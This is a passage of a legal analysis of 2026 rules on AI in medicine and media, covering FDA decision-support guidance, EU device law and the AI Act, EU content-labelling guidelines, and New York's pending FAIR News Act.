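The FDA said it had made some of the changes to "adapt to the times", according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the revision to the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation, including in generative AI. Neither reason addresses the FDA's earlier concern about software that gives a single answer. The 2026 guidance keeps the warning about automation bias, especially in urgent cases, but drops the passage on single answers without citing new evidence that clinicians handle them well.

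The case for the change is stronger than those reasons suggest. A list gives little protection if its second entry is there only to satisfy a regulator, and a busy doctor may just take the first. When a published guideline names one drug, the doctor can check the software's recommendation against it.

Diagnosis is harder to check in this way. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the agency's examples allows software to show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but for an individual patient the software itself will often determine this. An overconfident model would then leave out the alternatives in the cases where the doctor most needed to see them. The manufacturer could detect this during validation by testing how often the model was wrong when it gave only one diagnosis, but the guidance does not specifically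 recommend that test.

### A model that proposes one diagnosis

Suppose a hospital's language model reads the record of a woman who complains of tiredness and weight gain. It finds two blood test results typical of an underactive thyroid and proposes that diagnosis to her doctor, along with the results and a passage from a clinical guideline.

The model meets the conditions on input, because it reads written symptoms and individual test results. Its user is a doctor, as the exemption requires. Because it gives a single diagnosis, it would have been a device under the 2022 guidance. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA would probably not enforce the rules if other explanations were highly improbable and the doctor reviewed and finalised the diagnosis.

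The model's sources could still be a problem. In a similar example, the FDA allows software to summarise a radiologist's findings and recommend a diagnosis, but not if nobody can verify that the information it relies on comes from "well-understood and accepted sources". If the FDA applied the same limit here, a model that drew its answer from general training on internet text would have difficulty meeting it. A version that had to base each diagnosis on current guidelines would be more likely to meet it, provided it actually used them.

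The table shows how changes to the product affect its status, assuming that the doctor can review the basis for the advice except in the emergency, when she has too little time.

| Version of the software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one diagnosis; the alternatives are highly improbable | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Gives one diagnosis; the alternatives are plausible | Device | Device |
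| Gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses | Not a device | Not a device |
| Gives a ranked list after analysing a scan | Device | Device |
| Gives a ranked list after reading a radiologist's report of the scan | Not a device | Not a device |
| Warns a doctor that a patient may have sepsis | Device | Device |
| Gives the diagnosis to the patient instead of a doctor | Device | Device |

The manufacturer can move its product from the second row to the third without changing the model. The model may calculate the same probabilities for both products, but one shows only the most likely diagnosis and the other shows five. A share test would treat the two products alike. The FDA distinguishes them because a doctor who sees a list can compare the diagnoses.

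Software that ranks possible diagnoses from a scan is a device even if it explains each one fully and a doctor can review the advice, because the statute excludes all image analysis from the exemption. If the software instead works from a radiologist's reading of the scan, it can lose its device status even if nothing else about it changes.

Software that advises clinicians in an emergency can be regulated as a device even if it relies on a radiologist's report. The FDA gives the example of software that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. This is a device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Regulation therefore applies where fast advice may be most valuable but a wrong answer is hardest to catch. Manufacturers can still sell such software once they meet the device requirements.

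All these answers depend on what the maker intends the software to do. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside device law if its developer does not offer it for medical use, even if a doctor pastes a patient's whole record into it. A specialised product intended for the same use could be a device.

### Updating an AI device without a new review

Once software is a device, the manufacturer has to consider whether each improvement to the model needs a new FDA submission. It normally does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, better than a model that its developer could retrain every month.

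In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission. The statute is in force, but the FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, is not binding.

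A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer wants to make. The second is a protocol that covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the plan for a device that marks suspicious nodules on lung scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, as long as it still finds at least as many nodules in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. If a retrained version fails the test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A version that also diagnosed heart disease would need a new submission however well it performed, because the plan can't cover a new purpose.

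Such a plan keeps a regulated device's legal position steady while its model changes, which few other rules on AI involvement are designed to do. It works best when the manufacturer knows in advance what will change. This may be difficult for a company that builds its product on another firm's language model, because the next version could behave in ways the plan doesn't cover. Exempt software needs no plan, so its maker can replace the model at any time, provided the product still meets the four conditions.

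### Europe: Rule 11 and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, a binding law, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For devices in class IIa or higher, a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, must be involved. Mondaq's *From Complexity to Clarity* says that nearly all medical device software is now in class IIa or higher.

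Rule 11 has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review, so the thyroid model would be in class IIa at least, whether it gave one diagnosis or a list of five. An American hospital could buy the version that gives a list without any FDA involvement, but in Europe that version needs an outside assessment. The European rule is harder to avoid by changing what the screen shows, but it also covers modest tools whose advice any doctor could check.

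The device class also determines how the AI Act applies. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment under those laws. The thyroid model is high-risk because it is itself a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. It must therefore also meet the Act's own requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight.

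Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a binding regulation that amends the AI Act, postpones them for medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

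The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. For example, an AI feature that tidies the menu on an infusion pump would not count, but one that warns of a dangerous dose would. The change does little for diagnostic software that is itself a device, because such software does not have to be a component of anything to be regulated.

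The European Parliament wanted to move all the listed product laws, including those on medical devices, to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The final text did this only for machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe objected that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. It wanted manufacturers to follow a single set of rules under device law. The Omnibus instead requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because device law already protects people equally well.

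If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception spares manufacturers from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives them a reason not to change ageing models. Under the AI Act, systems that keep learning after sale do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out at the first one. This provision is similar to the American change control plan.

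### The proposal to change Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission wants the classes to match clinical risk more closely. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change which device rules appear in the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, medical devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied them. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected legislators to settle the overlap between the AI Act and the device rules during this revision.

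Lawyers disagree about how the new Rule 11 would classify software. Gleiss Lutz says that software for diagnosis or treatment would generally fall into class I, which it calls a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above. Mondaq says it is unclear how much software would move to a lower class.

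The answer would matter under both laws. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the main benefit of a lower class is that the manufacturer no longer needs a notified body. Without a notified body's assessment, the software would no longer meet the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. If Gleiss Lutz is right, a change to Rule 11 could therefore free the thyroid model from the AI Act's high-risk requirements even if medical devices stayed where they are in the Act's list.

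### California's notice on AI-written messages

Device law determines whether a doctor's software needs regulatory scrutiny, but it generally doesn't require anyone to tell the patient about the AI. California's AB 3030, a statute in force since 1 January 2025, requires disclosure for some messages. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a communication about a patient's clinical information, the communication must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human.

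A letter or email to a patient must carry the notice at the beginning, an online chat must display it throughout, and an audio message must include it at the start and again at the end. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters do not need a notice.

The duty doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Suppose the clinic's AI drafts an email explaining the thyroid result to the patient. The email needs the notice that AI wrote it if the system sends it automatically, but not if a nurse reads and approves it first, even if the nurse changes nothing.

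AB 3030's review test is stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because someone must actually review each message, while the FDA's condition requires only that the software enable a review. But AB 3030 does not say how thorough the review must be, so a nurse who approves 60 messages in ten minutes might still claim the exemption. The patient would receive no notice that might prompt questions, so an investigator would probably need the clinic's records to find out how long the nurse spent on each message.

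## European Union labelling: editing, deepfakes and reviewed news

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets three duties for AI-made content. Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it, and deployers must label both deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest, such as news. Each duty has its own threshold, so a picture can need a hidden mark but no label. Only the duty to label text has an exemption for human review, similar to California's exemption for clinic messages that a nurse has read. The article's other duties are to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or are exposed to one that recognises emotions or categorises people by biometric data.

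Article 50 is binding law and has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Act does not define standard editing or human review. The European Commission published its non-binding interpretation on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. In its view, the deployer is the newspaper that uses AI, not the journalists who follow its instructions. The duties also apply to a company outside the EU that posts a deepfake on a website accessible worldwide, because it can foresee that people in the EU will see it. A platform that only carries other people's deepfakes is not a deployer.

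### Standard editing

A provider need not mark output if its system only assisted with standard editing, or did not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent". The same three factors help determine whether a system has substantially altered its input.

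Suppose a mayor's office runs a speech through several AI tools. Correcting, translating or transcribing the speech requires no mark, but a five-sentence summary must be marked even if it is accurate, presumably because choosing what to leave out can change the message.

Rewriting is harder to classify. The Commission exempts minor stylistic polishing but requires a mark on a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning". That example suggests that all three must change, while the general test covers changes to meaning, style *or* intent. If a model made the mayor's dry speech rousing without altering any fact or promise, the provider might avoid the marking requirement under the example but not under the test. The test is the safer guide, since the Commission exempts polishing only when it leaves the style unchanged.

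The same chatbot may both correct and rewrite text. Because the exception applies to each output rather than to the system as a whole, a provider would have to distinguish requests for corrections from requests for rewrites. Marking everything would be simpler, but a detector would then find the same mark in a speech that a mayor wrote and the chatbot corrected as in one that the chatbot wrote.

Some output needs no mark, however much of it AI produced. The Commission excludes computer code, single words, image captions and messages that only other machines will read. A manufacturer can also leave AI-generated engineering designs unmarked if it takes precautions against misuse outside the company and only a limited group of professionals will use them. These exclusions cover output that is unlikely to mislead the public about its origin.

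### Changes between the draft and the final guidelines

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) had put several common edits on the other side of the threshold.

| What the AI does | Draft, May 2026 | Final guidelines, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | No mark | No mark |
| Translates a text | Mark | No mark |
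| Summarises a text | Mark | Mark |
| Blurs faces | Mark | No mark |
| Deletes or obscures a background | Mark | No mark |
| Adds colour to a black-and-white photograph | Mark | No mark |
| Alters a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

The Commission kept the definition of standard editing word for word but moved the examples from one list to the other. A summary of the draft by the law firm Covington (2026) had included translation and colourising among the changes that require a mark. A software company that planned on that basis in May might have built an unnecessary marking system for its translation tool.

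The change is easiest to defend for blurred faces, because viewers can see the blur and usually understand that it protects someone. Translation also aims to preserve meaning, but two exempt translations in a row can produce text that would need a mark. For example, a program that translated a Danish article into English and back would probably produce a paraphrase.

Colourising fits the definition less well. A black-and-white photograph does not record whether a coat was red or green, so any colour the model adds is a guess. In the draft, adding information to a picture was a reason to require a mark.

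Deleting a background can also remove the most important part of a picture, such as the empty seats behind a politician, which are evidence of how many people came to hear her. The final guidelines still require a mark when removing objects or people changes the meaning of a picture, so deleting the seats would probably need one. The software performs much the same operation when it deletes the wall behind a portrait, which rarely matters, and its provider cannot easily know which deletions change the meaning.

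### Deepfakes

A deployer's duty to label images, audio and video depends on what the audience would believe. Under the AI Act, a deepfake must resemble "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist, even a person who has never lived. A realistic video of an invented nurse recommending a medicine could be a deepfake. Content showing a dragon, or an elephant driving a car, is not a deepfake if it has no potential to mislead.

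The deployer's intentions don't affect whether a label is required. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. It needs a label even if she approved every word and the figures are all right, because the employees would think she had recorded the message. Some American states require proof that whoever distributed an election deepfake meant to deceive, but an authority in the EU only has to assess the content, its context and its likely audience.

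The Commission rejects the average viewer as the test for deepfakes, whereas California's election law uses a reasonable person standard. A video may count as a deepfake if it would fool children or elderly people whom the deployer can foresee watching it, even if most other adults would recognise it as fake. The deployer does not have to consider everyone who might eventually see a copy. For example, a company that shows a video only to subscribers need not assume that the general public will watch it.

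Whether realistic content counts as a deepfake can depend on context. Cinema audiences do not expect the landscape behind an actor to be real, so an AI-generated landscape in a feature film is not a deepfake. A fully AI-generated actor probably is, and so is a real actor whom AI has made look younger, although the U.S. Copyright Office treats the same effect as an assistive use that leaves copyright intact. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated background without a label, provided the picture does not mislead anyone about the car. The picture needs a label if AI makes the product look better than it is.

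The standard is stricter for news. Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture is normally a minor edit, but substantially changing the background of a journalistic photograph may make it a deepfake if the change goes beyond normal editorial practice.

Broadcasters thought the draft definition was much too broad. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) describes a June letter to the Commission in which the European Broadcasting Union and associations of private broadcasters predicted that trusted media would have to label far too much. ACT's *Joint Letter on AI Transparency and Labelling Guidelines* (2026), from an association of commercial broadcasters, warned of disproportionate and technically unworkable results.

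The final version partly meets these objections. The Commission added the passages on what audiences expect and limited the assessment to a foreseeable audience. It also added an example that does not count as a deepfake, in which a television presenter walks through mountains while an AI-altered background shows how far the glaciers have retreated. But it kept its broad reading of "existing", and a newspaper must still label a podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters.

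Deployers must disclose a deepfake even when it forms part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The American court that struck down California's AB 2839 objected to compulsory labels on satire because they would ruin the joke. The EU has instead tried to make the label less intrusive. When a deepfake is both informative and creative, the Commission requires the ordinary label.

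### Text on matters of public interest

Text cannot be a deepfake under the AI Act, which limits the term to images, audio and video. Deployers have to label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets this condition broadly. An article behind a paywall still counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, but a notice on a company's internal network does not. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any financial or cultural development that people may want to debate.

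The duty therefore reaches organisations that do not think of themselves as publishers. The Commission's examples include a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile, a listed company's report to investors, and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. A fantasy novel needs no label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

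The draft included the example of an academic paper comparing how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. The final version keeps the diets and the disease but replaces the academic paper with a lifestyle website. The Commission did not exempt academic papers as such, but many would need no label because it accepts peer review as human review.

A deployer may have to label an AI translation even if the translation software did not have to mark it. The exception for standard editing appears only in the provider's duty to mark output, not in the deployer's duty to label text. The Commission lists AI translations that a human has reviewed among the texts that need no label, which implies that unreviewed translations do need one. A news site that automatically publishes its articles in 12 languages would then have to label the translations or have someone review each of them.

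### What counts as human review

A text qualifies for the exemption if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. Editorial control means that an editor-in-chief or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that power in practice.

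If an editor only corrects the spelling of an AI-written article about hospital waiting times and checks that the headline fits before publishing it, the article needs a label. The newspaper can't rely on an editorial policy that required her to do more, or on a second AI system that checked the figures. The exemption assumes that a person has judged whether the article's claims are sound. Here nobody has, and readers wouldn't know that without a label.

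Now suppose she checks the figures against the hospital's data and approves the article, and the website's software then uses an AI model to shorten it for phones. The short version reports that waiting times rose but omits that they fell for children. A substantive AI edit after sign-off voids the exemption, because readers get a text she never approved. Correcting a comma would not void it. A second review should restore the exemption, because she would have examined the version readers see. A newsroom that uses AI to shorten or summarise finished articles may therefore have to move the editor's approval to the end of the process.

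The May draft included neither the rule on later edits nor the minimum requirement for fact-checking. The Commission also added automated review to the list of checks that do not count as review. These changes made the review test stricter but loosened the threshold for marking.

The stricter rules may matter most outside the press, because the Commission states that its description of review does not affect media companies' existing procedures and professional standards, which the companies may rely on to claim the exemption. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether a newspaper that normally prints news agency reports without checking every fact could do the same with an agency's AI-written reports and still claim the exemption. The newspaper could cite its usual practice, while a critic could cite the minimum of fact-checking.

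Editorial responsibility is easier to establish. The person or company that holds it must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their contact details easily, for example in a website's terms and conditions. Editorial responsibility alone doesn't remove the duty to label, so someone who self-publishes an AI-generated book on climate change must label it if no competent person has reviewed it.

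### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote, gives providers and deployers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate for that purpose. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Providers and deployers that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

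Under the Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards can claim the review exemption by applying their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff that ensure review before publication. They do not have to document the review of each text, so an inspector could read the policy without learning whether anyone had reviewed a particular article.

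The Commission also offers three free icons based on the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated" for fully AI-made content, another adds "modified" for content that AI has partly changed, and the third has no extra word. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the label more easily when it included a word such as "modified", but signatories may use the plain icon or an equivalent label of their own. Neither "generated" nor "modified" quite describes an AI draft that a human has heavily rewritten, because AI did not make all of the final text and did not start from human writing.

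Signatories must place the label where readers will see it immediately, such as near the headline, and may label only the AI-made part of a text where appropriate. The rules are looser for deepfakes in artistic works. An art gallery, for instance, can disclose them in a leaflet or on the entrance ticket.

The Code also sets a length threshold for providers, who need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens (the small pieces in which language models process text), or roughly 150 words of English. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that this figure was added in the final version. The experts chose it because current watermarks are too unreliable in shorter texts, not because of how much AI contributed. They expect the figure to fall as methods improve.

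Longer plain text needs only a watermark, while images, audio and video normally also need digitally signed metadata, which plain text cannot carry. The exception for short text does not change deployers' labelling duties. For example, a health charity that publishes a 100-word AI-written post about a vaccine must label it, even if it contains no watermark, unless someone has reviewed the post and the charity takes editorial responsibility for it.

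### The argument over the review exemption

Publishers and journalists' unions wanted an exemption that left editors free to use AI. EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent Europe's magazine and newspaper publishers, wanted clear labels on synthetic content that would not prevent editorial teams from using AI when a human reviews the final product and someone is legally or editorially responsible for it. Nyrud and Carlén (2026), lawyers for the Norwegian and Swedish journalists' unions, objected in February to a proposal that would have regulated editorial processes in detail. They argued the rules should presume editorial control at certain outlets that are legally responsible for what they publish.

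The final Code gives established media much of what the two lawyers wanted, though an outlet must apply its procedures, not just have them. The lawyers' argument has some force, because a newspaper can be sued for libel over a false sentence whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it, so it already has a reason to check. That reason is weaker when an error harms nobody in particular, as with an invented rainfall statistic, which would mislead readers but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

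Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* raises the question of what standard of review is sufficient, and connects it to the European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law under which media companies can declare that they subject AI-generated content to human review or editorial control. A company that makes this declaration in effect also claims the labelling exemption, so a weak review process could undermine both claims.

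The exemption is difficult to reconcile with the label's stated purpose. According to the Code, the label informs people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make an article more trustworthy, but it doesn't change whether a machine wrote it, so readers who want to know that will still want to know after an editor has checked the article.

The exemption makes more sense if the label is a warning that nobody has checked the text. That would also make it reasonable for deepfakes to have no such exemption, since an editor's approval does not make a fabricated voice authentic. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) describes a study of how European news organisations interpret the rule, what they tell audiences about AI and which editorial safeguards they report.

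### Transition dates

The labelling duties had no transition period, and authorities can fine deployers that ignore them. The Digital Omnibus regulation gave providers until 2 December 2026 to introduce marking for systems already on the market before 2 August. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output immediately.

The European Commission treats older text and older deepfakes differently. If a chatbot wrote an article on a matter of public interest in July 2026 and a website published it in September without review, the website had to label it. A deepfake video made that July apparently needs no label, regardless of when it is published, although the Commission encourages anyone who distributes older deepfakes to label them.

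## New York's bill on AI-generated news

New York's FAIR News Act, S.8451-B, would require a label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI, unless the content is eligible for copyright registration. This exception differs from the EU's, which covers text that has been reviewed. Under the New York bill, an editor's approval would not remove the duty to label the content, though her own writing might.

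The legislature passed the bill on 5 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451*. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) gives the votes as 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after she signed it. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) listed it among 388 bills awaiting her decision on 4 November. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that by 23 November she had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in one batch. She appears not to have acted on the FAIR News Act as of 5 December.

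### What the bill would cover

The bill defines news media as any publication or programming that provides "news, weather, traffic, sports, or entertainment reports or programming", in any medium. It sets no minimum audience or revenue, so a hobbyist's football newsletter would count. Read literally, "entertainment" also covers television dramas. The duty applies to anything accessible in New York, which includes most of the world's websites.

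The label would go at the top of the page, image or video, or a presenter would read it aloud at the start of an audio item. It would have to state that generative AI substantially created the content, but wouldn't have to identify which parts or which tool was used. The bill doesn't specify who must add the label. In the New York State Senate's text, the content itself "shall conspicuously imprint" the notice. It is therefore unclear whether a local station would be liable for a story that a national news agency had written with AI. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* warns that it could be, even if the station didn't know AI had been used.

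The bill does not define "substantially" either. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether using AI to polish grammar would be acceptable but using it for research would not. If a reporter uses a chatbot to find documents and then writes the story herself, it is hard to argue that AI "composed" or "authored" it, in the bill's words. The case is less clear if she writes the story and a chatbot rewrites it, because AI then composed the sentences but not the account of events.

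### What earlier versions required

The bill began as a much broader labour proposal. The text Senator Patricia Fahy introduced in July 2025 (available from the New York State Senate) required employers to tell their journalists when and how they used generative AI. It barred employers from letting anyone train AI on a journalist's work without the journalist's consent and a chance to bargain over payment. It also barred uses of AI that would cause employees to lose their jobs, hours or existing duties, and required employers to protect confidential sources from AI systems.

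Another section required human review of anything AI had created "in whole or in material part", by someone with the authority to approve, reject or change it. A reviewed story still needed the label, because the section described such stories as being published with the disclosure attached.

The legislature dropped all of these provisions and kept the label. The final bill doesn't require anyone to check an AI-written story, even though legislators cited false and misleading AI content as a reason for the bill. A newspaper could publish an invented quotation and still comply, as long as it labeled the story correctly.

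The copyright exemption was already in the 2025 text, so it was not a late concession to publishers. It mattered less in that version because a story exempt from the label might still have needed human review.

### How the copyright exemption works

The exemption applies if "the content is eligible for copyright registration", so a publisher would not have to register anything, only be able to.

Suppose a reporter writes three paragraphs about a warehouse fire, and a chatbot writes the other 15 from official statements. AI has substantially composed the story, so it needs a label unless the copyright exemption applies. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably register the story because copyright requires so little creativity, though the newspaper would have to disclaim the chatbot's paragraphs. If being registrable in this way makes the story "eligible", it needs no label.

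Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, thinks the exemption could protect many stories that journalists write with some AI help. The New York State Broadcasters Association goes further and says the law's practical effect "may be minimal", because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. On this reading, the duty would cover only content with almost no human authorship, such as automatic weather reports and unedited summaries. The word "substantially" would rarely decide a case, since AI could write 90% of an article without triggering the label if the other 10% was creative enough.

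Under the opposite reading, the chatbot's 15 paragraphs count separately from the rest of the story. They are not eligible for copyright, because the Copyright Office would exclude them from any registration, so the story needs a label. This reading fits the legislators' purpose better. They wrote of an "urgent need" to stop news companies from using AI at the expense of the public and news workers, and a label would let readers of the fire story know that a machine had written most of it.

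The wording nevertheless supports the first reading. "The content" most naturally means the same news content that would otherwise carry the label, and legislators who meant only the AI-made portion could have said so. Under the second reading, the exemption would almost never apply, since purely AI-made text is never eligible for copyright under the Copyright Office's approach. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The first reading weakens the label requirement, but fully automatic stories would still need a label.

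A court would also have to decide what counts as one piece of "content". A newspaper's front page can be eligible for copyright as a whole because editors chose and arranged the stories. If the whole front page counted as one piece, that arrangement could exempt every AI-written story on it. The bill lists pages, images, graphics and videos separately when it explains where the label goes, which suggests judging each published item by itself, as in the table.

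| Item | If eligibility depends on the whole item | If it depends on the AI-made parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report that AI writes and publishes automatically | Label | Label |
| Fire story with three human paragraphs and 15 by a chatbot | No label | Label |
| AI-generated picture above a human-written story | Label on the picture | Label on the picture |
| Human-written story with AI spelling corrections | No label | No label |

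The first reading also gives publishers a commercial reason to avoid the label. Only content ineligible for copyright would need one, so a newspaper that labelled a story would in effect concede that it had no copyright in the story and that a competitor could copy it. The newspaper could avoid both problems by having a journalist add something original, which might be a properly reported story or a new opening paragraph for the chatbot's draft.

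### The unions' case for the bill

Unions representing journalists, writers and broadcasters campaigned for the bill. In Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026), several unionised newsrooms argue that their contracts give them some protection against AI but state law gives them none. The Freelancers Union adds that most freelancers have no such contract. The Communications Workers of America says Business Insider announced mass layoffs of unionised staff and a full embrace of AI at the same time.

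These are better arguments for the job protections the legislature removed than for a label. After the vote, The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called the bill "an important first step".

Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, argues more directly for the label. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at any time and that nobody can enforce them. A statute would be more dependable for readers. Supporters also cite a survey in which more than 76% of Americans said they were concerned about AI stealing or reproducing journalism, according to Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026). That concern is about copying, so it is weak evidence that readers want labels on AI-written stories.

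Supporters have described the bill's threshold differently. In the memos, the unions' joint statement refers to content for which AI is "substantially used", the NewsGuild-CWA to any published news content in which AI "is used", and the Freelancers Union to content that AI has "generated or materially altered". The announcement of the bill's passage refers to disclosure "when news is not generated by a human being". Only this last description is close to what the bill would probably still cover after the exemption.

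### Objections from press freedom groups and publishers

The main objection to the bill is that it would force newsrooms to speak. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, distinguishes it from a recent New York law on synthetic performers in advertisements, because advertising is commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than editorial work. He also argues that requiring newsrooms to label only one technology makes them take a position in a public controversy. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, and cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court protected a newspaper's right to choose what it prints.

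The state's best answer is that the label would state a fact, not an opinion. Courts do let governments require accurate factual statements in commerce. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, describes a ruling that the social media company X must disclose its content moderation policies under another New York law. But the key question in that case was whether the speech was commercial, and news stories generally aren't commercial speech. FIRE, a free-expression group, rejects even the distinction between fact and opinion in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, and considers compelled metadata generally unconstitutional too. The Hawaii ruling on election disclaimers also counts against the bill. The bill would therefore be vulnerable in court, although a judge might be more receptive to a label that covered only fully automated news.

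Compelled disclosure can also discourage publication. RCFP's *The First Amendment challenge to New York’s platform disclosure law* argues that requiring social networks to explain how they handle reports of hateful conduct, as a 2022 statute did, makes some speech "costlier or riskier to distribute". A small newspaper that couldn't tell whether an AI-assisted story needed a label might decide not to run it.

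That uncertainty is the basis of a second constitutional objection. A law that affects speech must define its key terms well enough for people to know when it applies, and Calvert argues that "substantially" fails this test and leaves the attorney general to decide how much AI use counts. The exemption would spare many publishers that question, but they would instead have to predict how a New York judge would apply federal copyright law to a partly AI-written story.

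Calvert also points out that the exemption would not stop an investigation. The attorney general could use subpoenas to find out how a newsroom had made a story, even if the story turned out to be exempt. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects to this power, and FIRE warned in June that it could discourage critical coverage of the officials who enforce the law. An investigation could reveal much about a newsroom's reporting on the attorney general's office even if it led to none of the bill's modest fines.

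The bill would also let a judge issue an injunction ordering a publisher to stop violating the law, without proof that anyone had been harmed. Rottman fears that courts could use this power to halt publication. The power is narrower than he suggests, because a publisher could usually comply by adding the label. But a publisher that believed its story was exempt might have to choose between printing a label it thought false and withdrawing the story while it appealed.

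The broadcasters' remaining complaint is that liability would depend on the tools a newsroom used rather than on whether the story was true. They are right, but that applies to any label meant to tell readers where a text came from.

### Hochul's veto of accuracy warnings

On 20 November 2026 Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output "may be inaccurate". *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two legislators introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including the two of them. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

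Hochul wrote that she supports "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that this bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have applied to artistic or expressive content that nobody intends as fact, and she thought it might conflict with constitutional protections for speech. She could object similarly to the FAIR News Act, because its definition of news media includes entertainment. But the FAIR News Act is narrower in that it covers particular published items instead of every answer from every AI system.

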